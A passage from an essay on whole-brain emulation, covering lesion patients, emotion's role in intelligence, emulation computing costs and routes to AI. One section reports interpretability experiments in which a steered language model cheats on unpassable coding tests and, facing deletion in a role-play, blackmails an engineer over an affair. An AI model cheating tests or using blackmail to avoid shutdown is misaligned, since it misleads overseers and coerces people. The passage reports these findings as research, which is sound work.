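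The details of her case suggest otherwise. She had felt dizzy all her life, did not walk until she was four and never walked steadily. ScienceAlert's *This Woman Lived 24 Years Without Knowing* quotes the doctors as writing that she never ran or jumped, that nobody could understand her speech until she was six, and that she did not enter school. *Clinical and MRI findings of cerebellar agenesis in two living adult patients* (2016) describes a 61-year-old man with severe cognitive impairment and a 26-year-old woman with mild impairment, each of whom had only a small remnant of a cerebellum.

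In *Small but Mighty*, the psychologists Fiez and Stoodley (2024) call the idea that people can lack a cerebellum and be unaffected a "neuromyth". In every well-studied case, they write, the person had both motor and cognitive problems, such as late walking, slurred speech, delayed language, low intelligence or poor results at school. They were editing a journal issue on the cerebellum and language, and they openly want colleagues to take the cerebellum more seriously. But their claim is about the published cases, and the Chinese woman's history fits it.

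It is harder to establish how much of the impairment comes from the missing cerebellum. *Cerebellar Agenesis and Bilateral Polimicrogyria* notes that data on living patients are scarce and inconsistent, partly because so many die young. Whatever stopped the cerebellum from growing may also have damaged other parts of the brain, and both adults in the 2016 report had underdeveloped brainstems. People who manage well without a cerebellum may also go uncounted, because they may never have a reason to get a scan.

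These people show that a human being can talk and reason to some extent with a fifth of the usual neurons, but not that the other four-fifths contribute nothing. Fiez and Stoodley describe the cerebellum as a supporting actor. Damage to it doesn't cause paralysis or loss of language, but it makes movement, speech and sentence processing less coordinated. Many patients score within the normal range on standard tests but still cannot perform at their best or learn new things easily. Fiez and Stoodley also suggest that the cerebellum helps the cortex learn from a few trials by predicting what will happen next and correcting its errors. If they are right, an emulation without a cerebellum would lose some of the quick learning that makes a human brain attractive to copy.

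The elephant is a reason not to read too much into neuron counts. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel et al., 2014) reports 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, three times the human average. But 97.5% of them (251 billion) were in the cerebellum, which might reflect the elephant's specialised senses and movement. That leaves at most about six billion in the cerebral cortex, compared with 16 billion in ours.

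The number of neurons left out is also a poor measure of the computing resources a builder would save. The Japanese simulation of a cerebellum had only 5.4 trillion synapses, about 3% of the 170 trillion that Zanichelli and colleagues assume for the whole brain. Since synapses account for nearly all the computing resources needed to run a model, leaving out the cerebellum would reduce the total only slightly.

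People who have lost half the cerebrum are a better test, because they have also lost half the cortex. Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect one hemisphere to stop severe epilepsy, usually in children. *Reorganization of the Social Brain* gives IQ scores for three adults who had lost the right hemisphere. They averaged 93.7, against 98.8 for four healthy adults. The difference was small for verbal ability (100.3 against 103.5) and larger for perceptual tasks (83.7 against 94.5). A fourth patient, who had lost the left hemisphere, scored similarly, and all four patients had finished high school.

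These averages are very rough because each group had only three or four people, and patients well enough to take part in research are probably not typical. *Modified Vertical Parasagittal Sub-Insular Hemispherotomy* reports on a whole surgical series. Six of the patients, or 26%, had cognitive impairment too serious for them to take part in society. Most of the six were already impaired before surgery, so the operation may not have been the cause. All the others could attend a normal school or one adapted to their motor problems, and two had driving licences and university degrees.

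*Hemihydranencephaly*, a paper about people who lack a hemisphere from birth, cites a study of 71 children whose cognitive performance changed little after surgery. Severe epilepsy had often harmed their thinking already, which makes this result less impressive. The paper nevertheless concludes that one hemisphere and an apparently intact brainstem are enough for higher cognition to develop. According to an interview in Pitt Med's *Overheard*, patients with one hemisphere recognised both words and faces with about 80% accuracy, whichever hemisphere remained. This doesn't mean that half a brain has 80% of the ability of a whole one, because accuracy depends on how hard the test is.

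Brain scans suggest that increased communication between brain networks helps these people manage. Kliemann, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic Functional Connectivity of the Brain*, scanned six adults who had lost a hemisphere in childhood. The remaining hemisphere had the usual networks, with normal connections within each one but more communication than usual between them. Fisher, Albrechtsen and colleagues (2022), in *Case Report*, found the same increase in a high-functioning man whose surgery followed a stroke in middle age. His case suggests that a young brain's flexibility is not the whole explanation, though one man is not much evidence.

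Some people have lived without a cerebellum and others without half the cortex, but nobody has lived with both losses. A patient who lacks one structure may be relying on the other, so these cases don't show that a person could manage with neither the cerebellum nor that half of the cortex. A brain missing both would have around nine billion neurons, a tenth of the usual number.

A missing hemisphere also provides little evidence about fear or hunger, because the two hemispheres contain mostly the same kinds of machinery. A person with one of them still has circuits for fear, reward and appetite. The surgery removes a lot of tissue but hardly any type of function, and losing a type of function can be much worse. Dorit Kliemann points out in SciTechDaily's *Brain Scans Reveal How the Human Brain Compensates* that a very small lesion can sometimes have devastating effects.

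### Patients who reason well and choose badly

The best-known lesions of this kind are in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that connects reasoning with emotion. In *Descartes' Error* (1994), the neurologist Antonio Damasio described a patient he called Elliot, who had lost tissue there because of a brain tumour. Elliot still did very well on intelligence tests and could discuss the consequences of a decision sensibly. But he could spend an afternoon deciding how to sort documents, and he lost his job, his savings and his marriage. He seemed to feel very little, even when he talked about these losses.

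Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues devised a card game to reproduce the problem in the laboratory. Players choose 100 cards from four decks. In two of the decks, each card pays $100, but occasional penalties total $1,250 for every ten cards, a net loss of $250. Cards in the other two decks pay only $50, but the penalties total $250 for every ten cards, a net gain of $250. Healthy players gradually moved to the decks with the smaller payments, while patients like Elliot kept returning to the losing decks.

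In a second version, from 1997, the researchers measured how much the players' skin sweated. Healthy players began to sweat before reaching for a losing deck, even before they could say what was wrong with it, but the patients did not. Damasio concluded that emotional reactions in the body mark some options as bad and steer people away from them, and that reasoning alone is too slow to do this.

Later work has weakened the second half of that conclusion. In 2004 Tiago Maia and James McClelland questioned players more carefully and found that they usually knew which decks were better by the time they chose well. In 2005 Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah pointed out that the losing decks begin with a run of wins, so players must first learn to like them and then change their minds. When they moved some of the losses to the beginning, patients with the same kind of damage played about as well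 as healthy people. The patients may therefore have trouble abandoning an old preference, whether or not they lack a warning from the body.

Either way, Elliot's case counts against keeping only the reasoning in a copy of a human mind. He would pass most tests of intelligence but fail at almost any job. An emulation of him could not fill an ordinary social role, which is one of Sandberg and Bostrom's success levels for emulation.

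A woman known as SM lost both amygdalae, small structures deep in the brain, to a rare disease. In 2011 Justin Feinstein, Damasio and colleagues reported that she was not frightened by snakes, horror films or a haunted house. Her intelligence is roughly normal, but people have threatened her with a knife and a gun. The researchers thought she got into such situations partly because she failed to notice danger. A lack of fear might not matter for someone working alone on a proof, but a security guard or an investor would need some other source of caution.

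### Cutting functions out of a running copy

An emulation would allow experiments that nobody could do on a patient. Suppose engineers have a working emulation of a research chemist and have saved its state so that they can start again. They remove one part at a time and check after each cut whether the chemist can still plan a synthesis.

The engineers start by deleting the parts that model cell repair. Nothing changes that day, but after a week the chemist has forgotten what happened on Monday, because the deleted parts also made the proteins that make memories last. The engineers put back a simple rule for memory and leave the rest out. They then remove the control of breathing and temperature. The simulated body would die without it, so they also remove the lungs and blood, and the chemist keeps working. Next they remove hunger, so the chemist no longer stops for lunch. They have to be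 careful, because some circuits that make food rewarding also make a successful experiment rewarding.

Then they find whatever produces boredom and switch it off. The chemist now works on the same failed reaction for three months, whereas a human chemist would have used boredom as a rough rule for when to stop. The engineers could supply another rule, such as ending any project that has made no progress in two weeks, but they would then have replaced the function of boredom rather than shown that a chemist doesn't need it. Removing fear could have a similar result if the chemist became careless with explosives. Some cuts might also be harmless alone but disastrous together, if each function had compensated for the loss of the other. Twenty functions that can each be on or off have 2<sup>20</sup> combinations, just over a million, which is too many for the engineers to test by hand.

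The experiment separates two claims that are easy to confuse. One is that some intelligent system lacks a trait X. The other is that X can be cut from a human brain without destroying its intelligence. Write I(s) for "system s is intelligent", X(s) for "s has X", and b − X for a human brain with X removed. Then

there is some s with I(s) and not X(s)

does not imply I(b − X). A car travels without legs, but removing a horse's legs doesn't produce a car. A horse has no wheels to take over the work, and an existing human brain may likewise have nothing to take over the work of fear.

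If the chemist stays intelligent without hunger, then intelligence doesn't require hunger. Elliot's failures are evidence about human brains, but they don't show that every intelligent machine needs emotions, because somebody could design a machine that assigns values to options in an entirely different way.

One intelligent system that lacks a trait is enough to show that intelligence doesn't require it. Such an example is a reason to build a different kind of system, but it doesn't help anyone remove the trait from a copy of a human brain. Doing that would require knowing what the parts of the brain do, or finding out by removing parts in a very large number of trials, and emulation was attractive because its builders would not need this knowledge.

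### What machines have done without bodies

Today's AI systems have no cells to maintain, do not get hungry and do not sleep, yet in 2026 they did mathematics at the highest level. The Quantum Insider (2026), in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*, reported that a system using an unreleased Anthropic model had proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about the power of quantum computers. The system found the proof on the third day of a run. In December an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, as GeekRadar (2026) described in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*, by constructing "exotic" spheres, which match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. Turing had advised keeping a bodiless machine to branches of mathematics that make little use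 of diagrams, but this result is about shapes, and the model reached it without hands or a childhood spent moving among objects.

These proofs are close to the strongest possible evidence that mathematical ability does not require a living body or the brain functions that serve one. But mathematics is an unusually favourable case for the argument, because a proof is right or wrong regardless of who reads it, and proving a theorem does not require guessing what someone wants.

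Paid work is messier, and the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests AI agents on it with real freelance projects. The score is the share of projects in which the agent's result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a best score of 41.3%, for Claude Fable 5.2, and scores of about 21% for two other leading models.

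The best system still fell short on nearly 59% of the projects. Scores rose more than sixteenfold in about a year without anyone giving the agents bodies or appetites, which suggests that most of the missing ability was something other than human traits such as pride in one's work or the fear of losing a client. The scores don't rule out that the lack of such traits contributes to the remaining failures. Matching a professional on every project is also a strict target, since a second professional of equal skill would probably not do it either. But a freelance project ends when the client has the files. A job that lasts for years, with colleagues and rivals, might depend far more on the traits that Elliot had lost.

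### Human traits learned from text

Language models are imperfect examples of minds without human traits, because much of the text they learn from describes people who are afraid, bored or jealous. A model that has to predict what a frightened character will do next would benefit from some internal representation of fear.

Researchers at Anthropic looked for such representations in the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026, *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*). They had the model write about 205,000 short stories about characters who felt one of 171 emotions, with 12 stories on each of 100 topics for every emotion. They recorded the model's internal activity as it processed the stories, averaged it for each emotion and subtracted the average across all emotions. This gave each emotion a "vector", a pattern of activity that goes with that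 emotion in many contexts. The fear vector, for example, became more active as the dose of painkiller in a user's message rose to a dangerous level while the rest of the message stayed the same.

The researchers then added or subtracted these patterns while the model was working, a technique called steering. In one experiment, the model had to write code that passed tests no honest solution could pass, so it could either admit this or cheat. As the researchers turned the "desperate" vector from strongly negative to strongly positive, the rate of cheating rose from about 5% to about 70%. The "calm" vector had the opposite effect. With the desperate vector turned up, the model sometimes cheated without any sign of desperation in what it wrote.

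Another test resembles the experiment on the emulated chemist. The model played an email assistant that was about to be wiped, and it had learned that the person responsible was having an affair. When the researchers reduced the "nervous" vector, the model became more likely to blackmail him and expressed few of the moral doubts that usually appeared in its reasoning. A moderate increase in anger also led to more blackmail, but at high levels of anger the model told the whole company about the affair, which left it with nothing to threaten him with.

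Other groups have found similar patterns in other models. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that steering worked in all nine small models tested, including some that had not been trained as assistants. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) found emotion representations that were consistent across datasets and languages. In *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents* (2026), Sun, Li and colleagues found that particular emotions could improve a model's abilities and safety, though making the emotion stronger did not always increase the effect.

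Sofroniew and colleagues describe "functional emotions" in a model, which shape its behaviour as an emotion might shape a person's, but they say explicitly that these don't imply any subjective experience. They found representations in the model's activity of whichever emotion was relevant at a given point in the text, but no lasting emotional state. Models have presumably learned the concepts of hunger and fatigue too, but these seldom appear when a model acts as an assistant, except in roleplay.

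The systems that proved theorems in 2026 are therefore good evidence that intelligence doesn't need a body, but weaker evidence that it doesn't need human traits. They probably contain something that serves some of the functions of fear or calm. Steering shows that these representations affect what a model does, but a model might prove theorems just as well without them. The cleanest test would be to train an equally capable model on text without any emotional content, but nobody has done this. Chess programs that learn only by playing against themselves are a purer case, because they have absorbed nothing from human writing. They beat every human player, but they can't do anything else.

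### Whether human traits do useful work

Hanson doubts that much of the human mind is dispensable. He describes a view, common among people who expect AI to advance quickly, that once machines had displaced us they would drop most of what makes humans distinctive, including language, laughter, love, art, families, friendship, law and markets. He replies in his post that most of these features "seem to me functional", and that something like them would be useful in most large advanced societies.

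Hanson's reply depends on what he means by intelligence. He thinks people mostly use the word for "mental betterness", being better at mental tasks in general, and he sees no reason why this should be simple. Each task may have a simple solution, but humans do a very wide range of tasks, and a system that does them all may have to be complicated. By contrast, brain cells do fairly simple things in the regions researchers can already model, such as those that first process sights and sounds. Hanson therefore bets that a good model of a brain cell is easier to find than a program that can replace a whole brain. He accepts that he could lose this bet if people found a much simpler design for intelligence than evolution did.

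Hanson's expectations about timing have not held up. When he wrote the post, successful AI systems could do only a small range of the things people do. They can now do a wide range, and they reached this point while researchers still could not predict a worm's behaviour from its 302 neurons. But this doesn't show that intelligence is simple. The largest language models contain at least hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers, and nobody fully understands how they work. They may be as complicated as Hanson expected, with the complexity coming from training instead of a brain scan.

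Hanson's claim that human traits are useful has held up better. SM, who lacks fear, walks into danger, and a language model is more likely to resort to blackmail when its nervousness is turned down. But Hanson's argument requires only something like the human trait, which is much less than a copy of it. A trading program can have a limit on its losses instead of a fear of ruin, and a research agent can have a budget for each idea instead of boredom. These substitutes are crude, and a person's fear responds to dangers that no programmer thought of. But they are far cheaper than a brain scan, and their owners can adjust them.

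Status-seeking is harder to judge, because much of its use comes from living among others. A machine that proves theorems alone doesn't need a reputation, but a thousand AI agents working on one large project need some way to tell which of them do reliable work. People use reputation for this, and the agents could use a shared record of past results. Whether they would also have to care about their place in it, as people do, probably depends on whether they have another reason to do the work well.

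## Whether running a copy would waste computing power

Anyone who wants an emulation for the work it can do will have to pay for its computing by the hour. Waste, in this context, is computing spent on detail that does not improve the work done. If C is the cost of running a system and Q is the quality of its work, then

waste = C(copy) − the lowest C(s) of any system s with Q(s) ≥ Q(copy)

Running a copy of a human brain could take a lot of computing power, but it would waste that power only if a system that needed less could do the job as well. That system might be a simpler model of the same brain or an AI not based on brains.

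Whether simulating a detail wastes computing power depends on what the emulation is for. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that emulating a computer down to its electronics would usually be inefficient and add little, but might be needed to reproduce an analogue video effect. Simulating an accountant's brain chemistry might be wasteful for preparing tax returns but essential for predicting how that accountant would react to a sedative.

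### The brain's 20 watts

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, roughly the power of a dim light bulb. A digital copy would not inherit this efficiency. When signals reach a neuron, charged particles flow through its membrane and change its voltage, with no calculation needed. A computer simulating the neuron has to fetch the old voltage and the inputs from memory, multiply and add them, write the result back, and repeat these steps every fraction of a millisecond.

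*Energetics of the brain and AI* (Sandberg, 2016) cites a calculation that the brain spends about 10<sup>-10</sup> joules on each spike and 10<sup>-14</sup> joules on each signal that crosses a synapse. At 10<sup>11</sup> spikes and 10<sup>15</sup> synaptic signals a second, the spikes use about 10 watts and the signals use about another 10. Nvidia's H100, a GPU widely used for AI, draws up to 700 watts and performs 67 trillion general-purpose floating-point operations a second, the kind that brain models need. Each operation therefore uses about 10<sup>-11</sup> joules, so one addition takes about a thousand times as much energy as a synaptic signal.

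A model also needs many operations for each signal. The five-compartment model from the 2025 survey performs 80,000 operations a second for each synapse, although an average synapse carries only about one signal a second. The arithmetic alone would occupy 209,000 H100s, which would draw about 146 megawatts, or seven million times as much as a brain. Newer chips do more computation per watt, but each chip also draws more power. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) puts the power rating of Nvidia's R200 at 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts, which implies that one GPU uses as much power as about a hundred brains.

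Better hardware could close much of the gap, but physics sets a limit. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information takes at least kT ln 2 joules, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. Sandberg calculates that 20 watts at body temperature allows at most 1.6 × 10<sup>22</sup> erasures a second, but the formula gives less than half that, about 7 × 10<sup>21</sup>. A copy at level 5 of the roadmap, which models the currents inside each neuron, needs 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP/s, and each of those operations normally erases many bits. No ordinary computer could therefore run such a copy on 20 watts at body temperature. Only a reversible computer, which mostly avoids erasing bits, might be able to.

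None of this shows that AI must use more energy than people do. The physicist Lawrence Krauss argued in 2015 that a computer with the capability of a human mind would need over 10 terawatts, and that engineers would need about 120 years to bring this down to the brain's level. Sandberg replied that people and machines do not necessarily need the same energy for the same task. A computer can sort a list of a thousand numbers in microseconds, while a person needs about an hour. An emulated person would also need about an hour, unless the emulation ran faster than real time. The computer would waste computing power by calculating the activity of billions of neurons to do a job it could have done directly almost at once.

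### The price at each level of detail

An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and rents for about $2 an hour. A copy needs enough GPUs to do the arithmetic and enough to hold the model, so whichever number is larger sets the price. At level 3, which tracks only the average activity of groups of neurons, the roadmap's figures give

arithmetic: 10<sup>15</sup> ÷ (6.7 × 10<sup>13</sup>) ≈ 15 GPUs

memory: 50 terabytes ÷ 80 gigabytes = 625 GPUs

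The price is therefore 625 × $2, or $1,250 an hour. With the corrected figure of 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s for level 4, the same calculation gives the following results for finer levels.

| Level | GPUs for arithmetic | GPUs for memory | Price per hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3: groups of neurons | 15 | 625 | $1,250 |
| 4: individual spiking neurons | 150,000 | 100,000 | $300,000 |
| 5: currents within neurons | 150 million | 125,000 | $300 million |
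| 6: chemical concentrations | 150 billion | 12.5 million | $300 billion |

A senior professional costs perhaps $200 an hour. A level 3 copy would cost about six times as much, a gap that a few years of falling prices could close. A level 4 copy would cost 1,500 times as much as the professional. A level 5 copy would cost $2.6 trillion a year, and a level 6 copy would cost about twenty times world economic output. Whether emulation is affordable therefore depends mostly on how much detail a copy needs. Most of the experts at the 2007 workshop favoured levels 4 to 6, so level 3, the only cheap level in the table, is probably not an option.

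The table also assumes that every GPU works at full speed, which is unrealistic. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of 86 billion simple neurons and 100 trillion synapses that ran on 18,432 nodes of LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. The model sustained 24.44 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s. Each node can reach 120.6 × 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP/s, so the model used only about 1% of the available speed.

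As in the earlier human-sized simulations, much of the difficulty is moving data. The average message reporting spikes was only 357 bytes, while network links typically work best with packets of 4,000 to 8,000 bytes. If a level 4 copy also ran at 1% of peak speed, the real price would be a hundred times the one in the table.

### Calculating only when neurons fire

The most promising saving is to leave a synapse alone until a signal reaches it. Between signals, the quantities that describe a synapse simply decay towards their resting values. A program can therefore skip thousands of small steps and use one formula to find the value when the next signal arrives:

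x(t) = x(t<sub>0</sub>) e<sup>−(t − t<sub>0</sub>)/τ</sup>

Here x is measured from its resting value, t<sub>0</sub> is the time of the last signal, and τ sets the speed of the decay. The full update takes about 100 operations. At one signal a second, it replaces the five-compartment model's 80,000 operations, an 800-fold reduction.

The saving for the whole brain is much smaller, because the neurons' voltages keep changing between spikes and the program still has to update them at every step, which takes 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s. The total falls 44-fold, from 1.4 × 10<sup>19</sup> to about 3.2 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s. Zanichelli and colleagues expect this method to reduce the total by several orders of magnitude even for this model, but by their own figures, the computation needed to update the neurons limits the saving to 47-fold. They also warn that the savings shrink in densely connected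 networks with a lot of firing, where keeping track of the signals itself takes a lot of computation.

If the emulation skips silent synapses, about 4,800 GPUs could do the arithmetic, but those synapses still take up memory. Storing all 170 trillion synapses at 16 bytes each takes 2.7 petabytes, or the memory of 34,000 GPUs. Memory therefore determines how many GPUs are needed, and the price falls from $418,000 an hour to $68,000.

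Feng and colleagues saved memory by having their program regenerate most of the details of its synapses from a random-number formula whenever a neuron fires, instead of storing them. In a test, this and a more compact index cut memory use to 21.8% of the original. But the method works only because the model's wiring was random to begin with and its synapses never change. No short formula generates the wiring of a particular person's brain, and learning would keep altering that wiring.

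### About $40,000 an hour

A memo posted online in 2026 combines event-driven calculation with several other savings. Its author, with help from an AI model, makes a rough estimate that a human emulation that can learn would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100s. The central estimate is 20,000, which would cost $40,000 an hour, and the emulation might run up to five times as fast as a person. The author expects the world's AI hardware to equal about 40 million H100s by the end of 2026, so 1% of it could run 20 emulations at the central estimate.

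The range looks too low for the memory involved. The memo says that the synapses would fill 3 to 5 petabytes, which would take 37,500 to 62,500 GPUs at 80 gigabytes each. An appendix explains most of the difference. It starts from 5 petabytes, which includes the extra data that synapses need for long-term learning, and reduces this to about 3.5 by storing many numbers in 16 bits instead of 32. The central and low estimates also assume pruning, which deletes the weakest synapses and leaves about 2 petabytes in the central estimate and 1 in the low one. The main text treats pruning as a way to reduce the cost further, but the range already includes it.

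Without pruning, the emulation would need about 44,000 GPUs and cost $88,000 an hour. If the data for learning had to stay in 32 bits, the appendix's figure of 4.5 petabytes would imply 56,000 GPUs and $112,000 an hour.

Pruning is reasonable because synapses vary greatly in strength and engineers routinely prune artificial networks. But nobody has validated it in a detailed model of a brain. Many weak synapses might matter together, and a synapse that is weak today might be the beginning of a new memory. Modellers could start by deleting the weakest connections in the fly model that correctly predicted 91% of tested responses, then checking how many of its predictions are still correct. Because the model's connections are fixed, this would not show how pruning affects learning.

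Even with pruning, emulation does very badly in the memo's comparisons. An emulation at $40,000 an hour costs 200 times as much as a professional at $200. If it ran at five times human speed, an hour's worth of human work would cost $8,000, still 40 times the professional's rate. The comparison with a professional is the fairest one, because a good emulation of a professional would do the same work. Copying the emulation wouldn't lower this cost, since a thousand copies need a thousand times as many GPUs.

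The gap with AI is far larger. A 2,000-word document takes about 3,000 tokens, the word fragments that AI companies charge for. At $10 to $30 per million tokens, it would cost 3 to 9 cents. An emulated writer who took several hours would cost over $100,000, at least a million times as much. This comparison is biased toward AI because it assumes the two documents are equally good and ignores the text that many models generate while working out an answer. But even if the AI needed a hundred times as many tokens, the emulation would still cost about 10,000 times as much.

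In the memo's hardware comparison, the 20,000 GPUs that run one emulation could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 instances of a leading AI model, at 8 to 16 GPUs each. Even if future models needed 100 GPUs each, the same hardware could run 200 instances.

### How much computing the brain's work requires

These comparisons take the emulation's level of detail as given. Joseph Carlsmith instead consulted more than 30 experts to estimate how much computing would be enough to do what the brain does by any method. His report for the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), concludes that 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the brain, given the right software. He puts the chance of needing more than 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s at under 10%.

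Carlsmith places the most trust in estimates based on counting signals. If the brain has 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses and each neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second, about 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> signals cross synapses every second. Allowing 1 to 100 operations for each signal gives 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s. Allowing 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s for each of 10<sup>11</sup> neurons gives the same range. Carlsmith thinks this range probably covers learning, though he considers learning one of the largest uncertainties. He expects neuromodulators and similar signals to add little, because they mostly act slowly and on whole groups of cells.

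The five-compartment model requires 1.4 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s, 14,000 times Carlsmith's best guess. Fifteen GPUs could do the arithmetic at the lower figure for $30 an hour, much less than a professional's wage. The gap between the two figures doesn't show that over 99.99% of an emulation's computing would be waste.

Much of the gap between the two estimates comes from how they count operations. Carlsmith counts a synapse's operations only when a signal arrives, which is also how event-driven calculation works. Calculated that way, the five-compartment model needs about 320 times as much computing power as his best guess, but only about three times the top of his range. Nearly all of the remaining computation simulates the electrical behaviour inside neurons. It would be wasted if a simpler model of the neuron would do, but nobody knows yet whether one would.

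The $30 figure also understates the price of a copy, because Carlsmith assumes the computer has all the memory it needs. A system that stored just one byte for each of 170 trillion synapses would need 2,125 GPUs and cost $4,250 an hour. A system could cost close to $30 only if it did the brain's work without storing the brain's wiring, so it would not be a copy.

Carlsmith's summary of his findings, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), compares his approach to planning a bridge by studying an old one. If the old bridge contains 100,000 bricks, 100,000 bricks are enough to cross the river. A better design might need far fewer, but counting the bricks doesn't reveal that design. In the same way, matching the brain might take much less than 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, but the estimate doesn't show how to write the software. Emulation appeals to people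 because it promises to avoid the need to design that software, so some of the extra computing may be necessary because no one knows a better design.

Carlsmith also estimated the brain's computing needs by scaling up from the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye, and the wide range of results shows how uncertain these estimates are. Moravec had estimated that detecting edges and motion as the retina does takes 10<sup>9</sup> calculations a second, which scales up to between 10<sup>12</sup> and 10<sup>15</sup> for the whole brain. But the retina does more than that, and scaling up from neural networks that predict its output in more detail gives 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>20</sup>. Carlsmith treats the higher figures as weak evidence, since the networks may use far more computing than the task needs. If those figures are right, much less of an emulation's computing would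 be wasted.

The estimate still partly supports the claim that running a copy would waste computing power. If Carlsmith is roughly right, hardware that can do the brain's work already exists at an ordinary price, but we lack the software. Whoever finds that software will have little reason to run a detailed copy of a brain just to do that work.

### Special chips, imitation and falling prices

Neuromorphic chips keep memory close to the circuits that use it and do most of their computing only when a spike arrives. One of the largest systems, Intel's Hala Point at Sandia National Laboratories, supports over 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. About 75 such machines would provide enough neurons for a human brain, but providing 170 trillion synapses would take more than 1,300. Intel rates each machine at up to 2,600 watts, so together they would draw up to about 3.5 megawatts. That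 is far less than 146 megawatts, but still as much power as 170,000 brains use. Hala Point's neurons are also usually much simpler than five-compartment ones.

Sandberg thinks that special hardware can save one or two orders of magnitude, and simpler neuron models about two more. These savings would reduce energy use and arithmetic, but they would do less to lower the price of an emulation that already uses event-driven calculation, because memory for synapses is its main cost.

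A more radical option, called distillation, is to train a smaller network to imitate the emulation. The emulation has to run while the smaller network learns from it. At $40,000 an hour, a year of its behaviour at normal speed would cost $350 million, which is affordable if the smaller network can replace thousands of emulations. Training would be quicker if the network could learn from the spikes in each brain region as well as from what the emulation said and did.

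According to the memo, imitating the next few seconds of behaviour would probably take fairly little computing power, but it is much less certain that this holds for how a person's beliefs and memories develop over years. An employer might not care about that long-term development if the network did good work today. But the network would match the emulation's outputs by whatever rule the training found, so it would be a simulation, and its owner would have an ordinary AI trained on unusually expensive data.

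A fall in the price of memory would help most. The memo's emulation would have to become 200 times cheaper to cost no more than a professional. Sandberg and Bostrom found that the amount of memory a dollar buys grew tenfold every 4.8 years. At that rate, a 200-fold fall in price would take 11 years, but their data end before 2008 and the trend may not have lasted.

Emulations depend heavily on memory and data transfer, which have also improved more slowly than arithmetic. Zanichelli and colleagues compare the Japanese supercomputer Earth Simulator in 2004 with the American El Capitan in 2024. The newer machine is about 42,400 times as fast but has only 540 times as much memory. Peak arithmetic speed has tripled every two years, while the speed at which chips fetch data from memory has grown about 1.6-fold and the speed of the links between chips 1.4-fold.

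Cheaper hardware lowers the price of running both a brain copy and an AI. If producing a document with a copy costs a million times as much as producing it with an AI, and both prices fall tenfold, the ratio stays the same. By then a copy may be affordable for someone who wants one for reasons other than its work, but an employer who only wants the document will still use the AI.

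## Building from the top down, training on data, and borrowing from the brain

The AI systems that make brain emulation look so resource-intensive were built without scanning a brain. Bostrom's 2014 article in The Conversation contrasts two ways of creating a machine mind. In the top-down approach, programmers work out from first principles how an intelligent system should operate, with little or no use of biology. The other is emulation, which Bostrom discussed under the heading "Plagiarising nature" because its builders copy a mind that already works. He thought emulation would require very sophisticated technology but "no new deep theoretical breakthrough".

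Bostrom preferred the top-down approach to borrowing from the brain. A student who works out the answers in an exam probably understands the subject better than one who copies a classmate. Programmers who derived a design themselves would likewise probably understand it, and Bostrom hoped they could prove theorems about how the system would behave as it became more intelligent.

The approach works well when programmers can state the task exactly. For example, a route planner has to find the shortest path through a road network. In 1956 the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra devised a method that provably always finds it, and he didn't need to study how people navigate. Conversation is much harder to handle this way because nobody can write down exactly what makes a reply good.

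An exact definition may not be enough either. AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, is a mathematical definition of an ideal agent. The agent considers every program that could have produced its observations so far and gives a program of n bits a weight of 2<sup>−n</sup>, so simpler explanations count for more. It then chooses the action with the highest expected reward. Bostrom says AIXI would be superintelligent with enough computing power, but that the amount required is physically impossible.

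### Task, method and mechanism

In his book *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of description for a system that processes information: its task, its method, and its physical mechanism. His example was a cash register, whose task is to add up prices. It might do this by adding decimal digits from right to left and carrying, or by working in binary, and its mechanism might be gears or transistors. Many methods can perform the same task, and many mechanisms can carry out the same method.

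The routes to AI differ in the level at which their builders begin.

| Route | Task | Method | Physical mechanism |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top-down approach | Builders define it | Builders derive it from the task | Any suitable computer |
| Trained network | Builders set a goal and supply examples | It emerges during training | Any suitable computer |
| Brain-inspired AI | Builders define it, often by asking what a brain circuit is for | Builders adapt principles from the brain | Usually an ordinary computer |
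| Whole-brain emulation | It comes with the copy | It comes with the copy | Builders reproduce the brain's mechanism in software |

Trained neural networks fit neither of Bostrom's two descriptions. To train a language model, designers choose a network whose behaviour depends on a long list of adjustable numbers, θ. They also choose a goal, which is to predict each word (strictly, each token) of a text from the words before it. The network assigns a probability to every possible next word, and its error, or loss, is the average over the text of

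L(θ) = −log p<sub>θ</sub>(next word | earlier words)

A learning rule then nudges the numbers in the direction that reduces the loss fastest, with η setting the size of the step:

θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

Neither formula contains any grammar or chemistry. If the finished network can answer a question about chemistry, its method emerged during training, and the designers have to study it afterwards, much as biologists study an animal.

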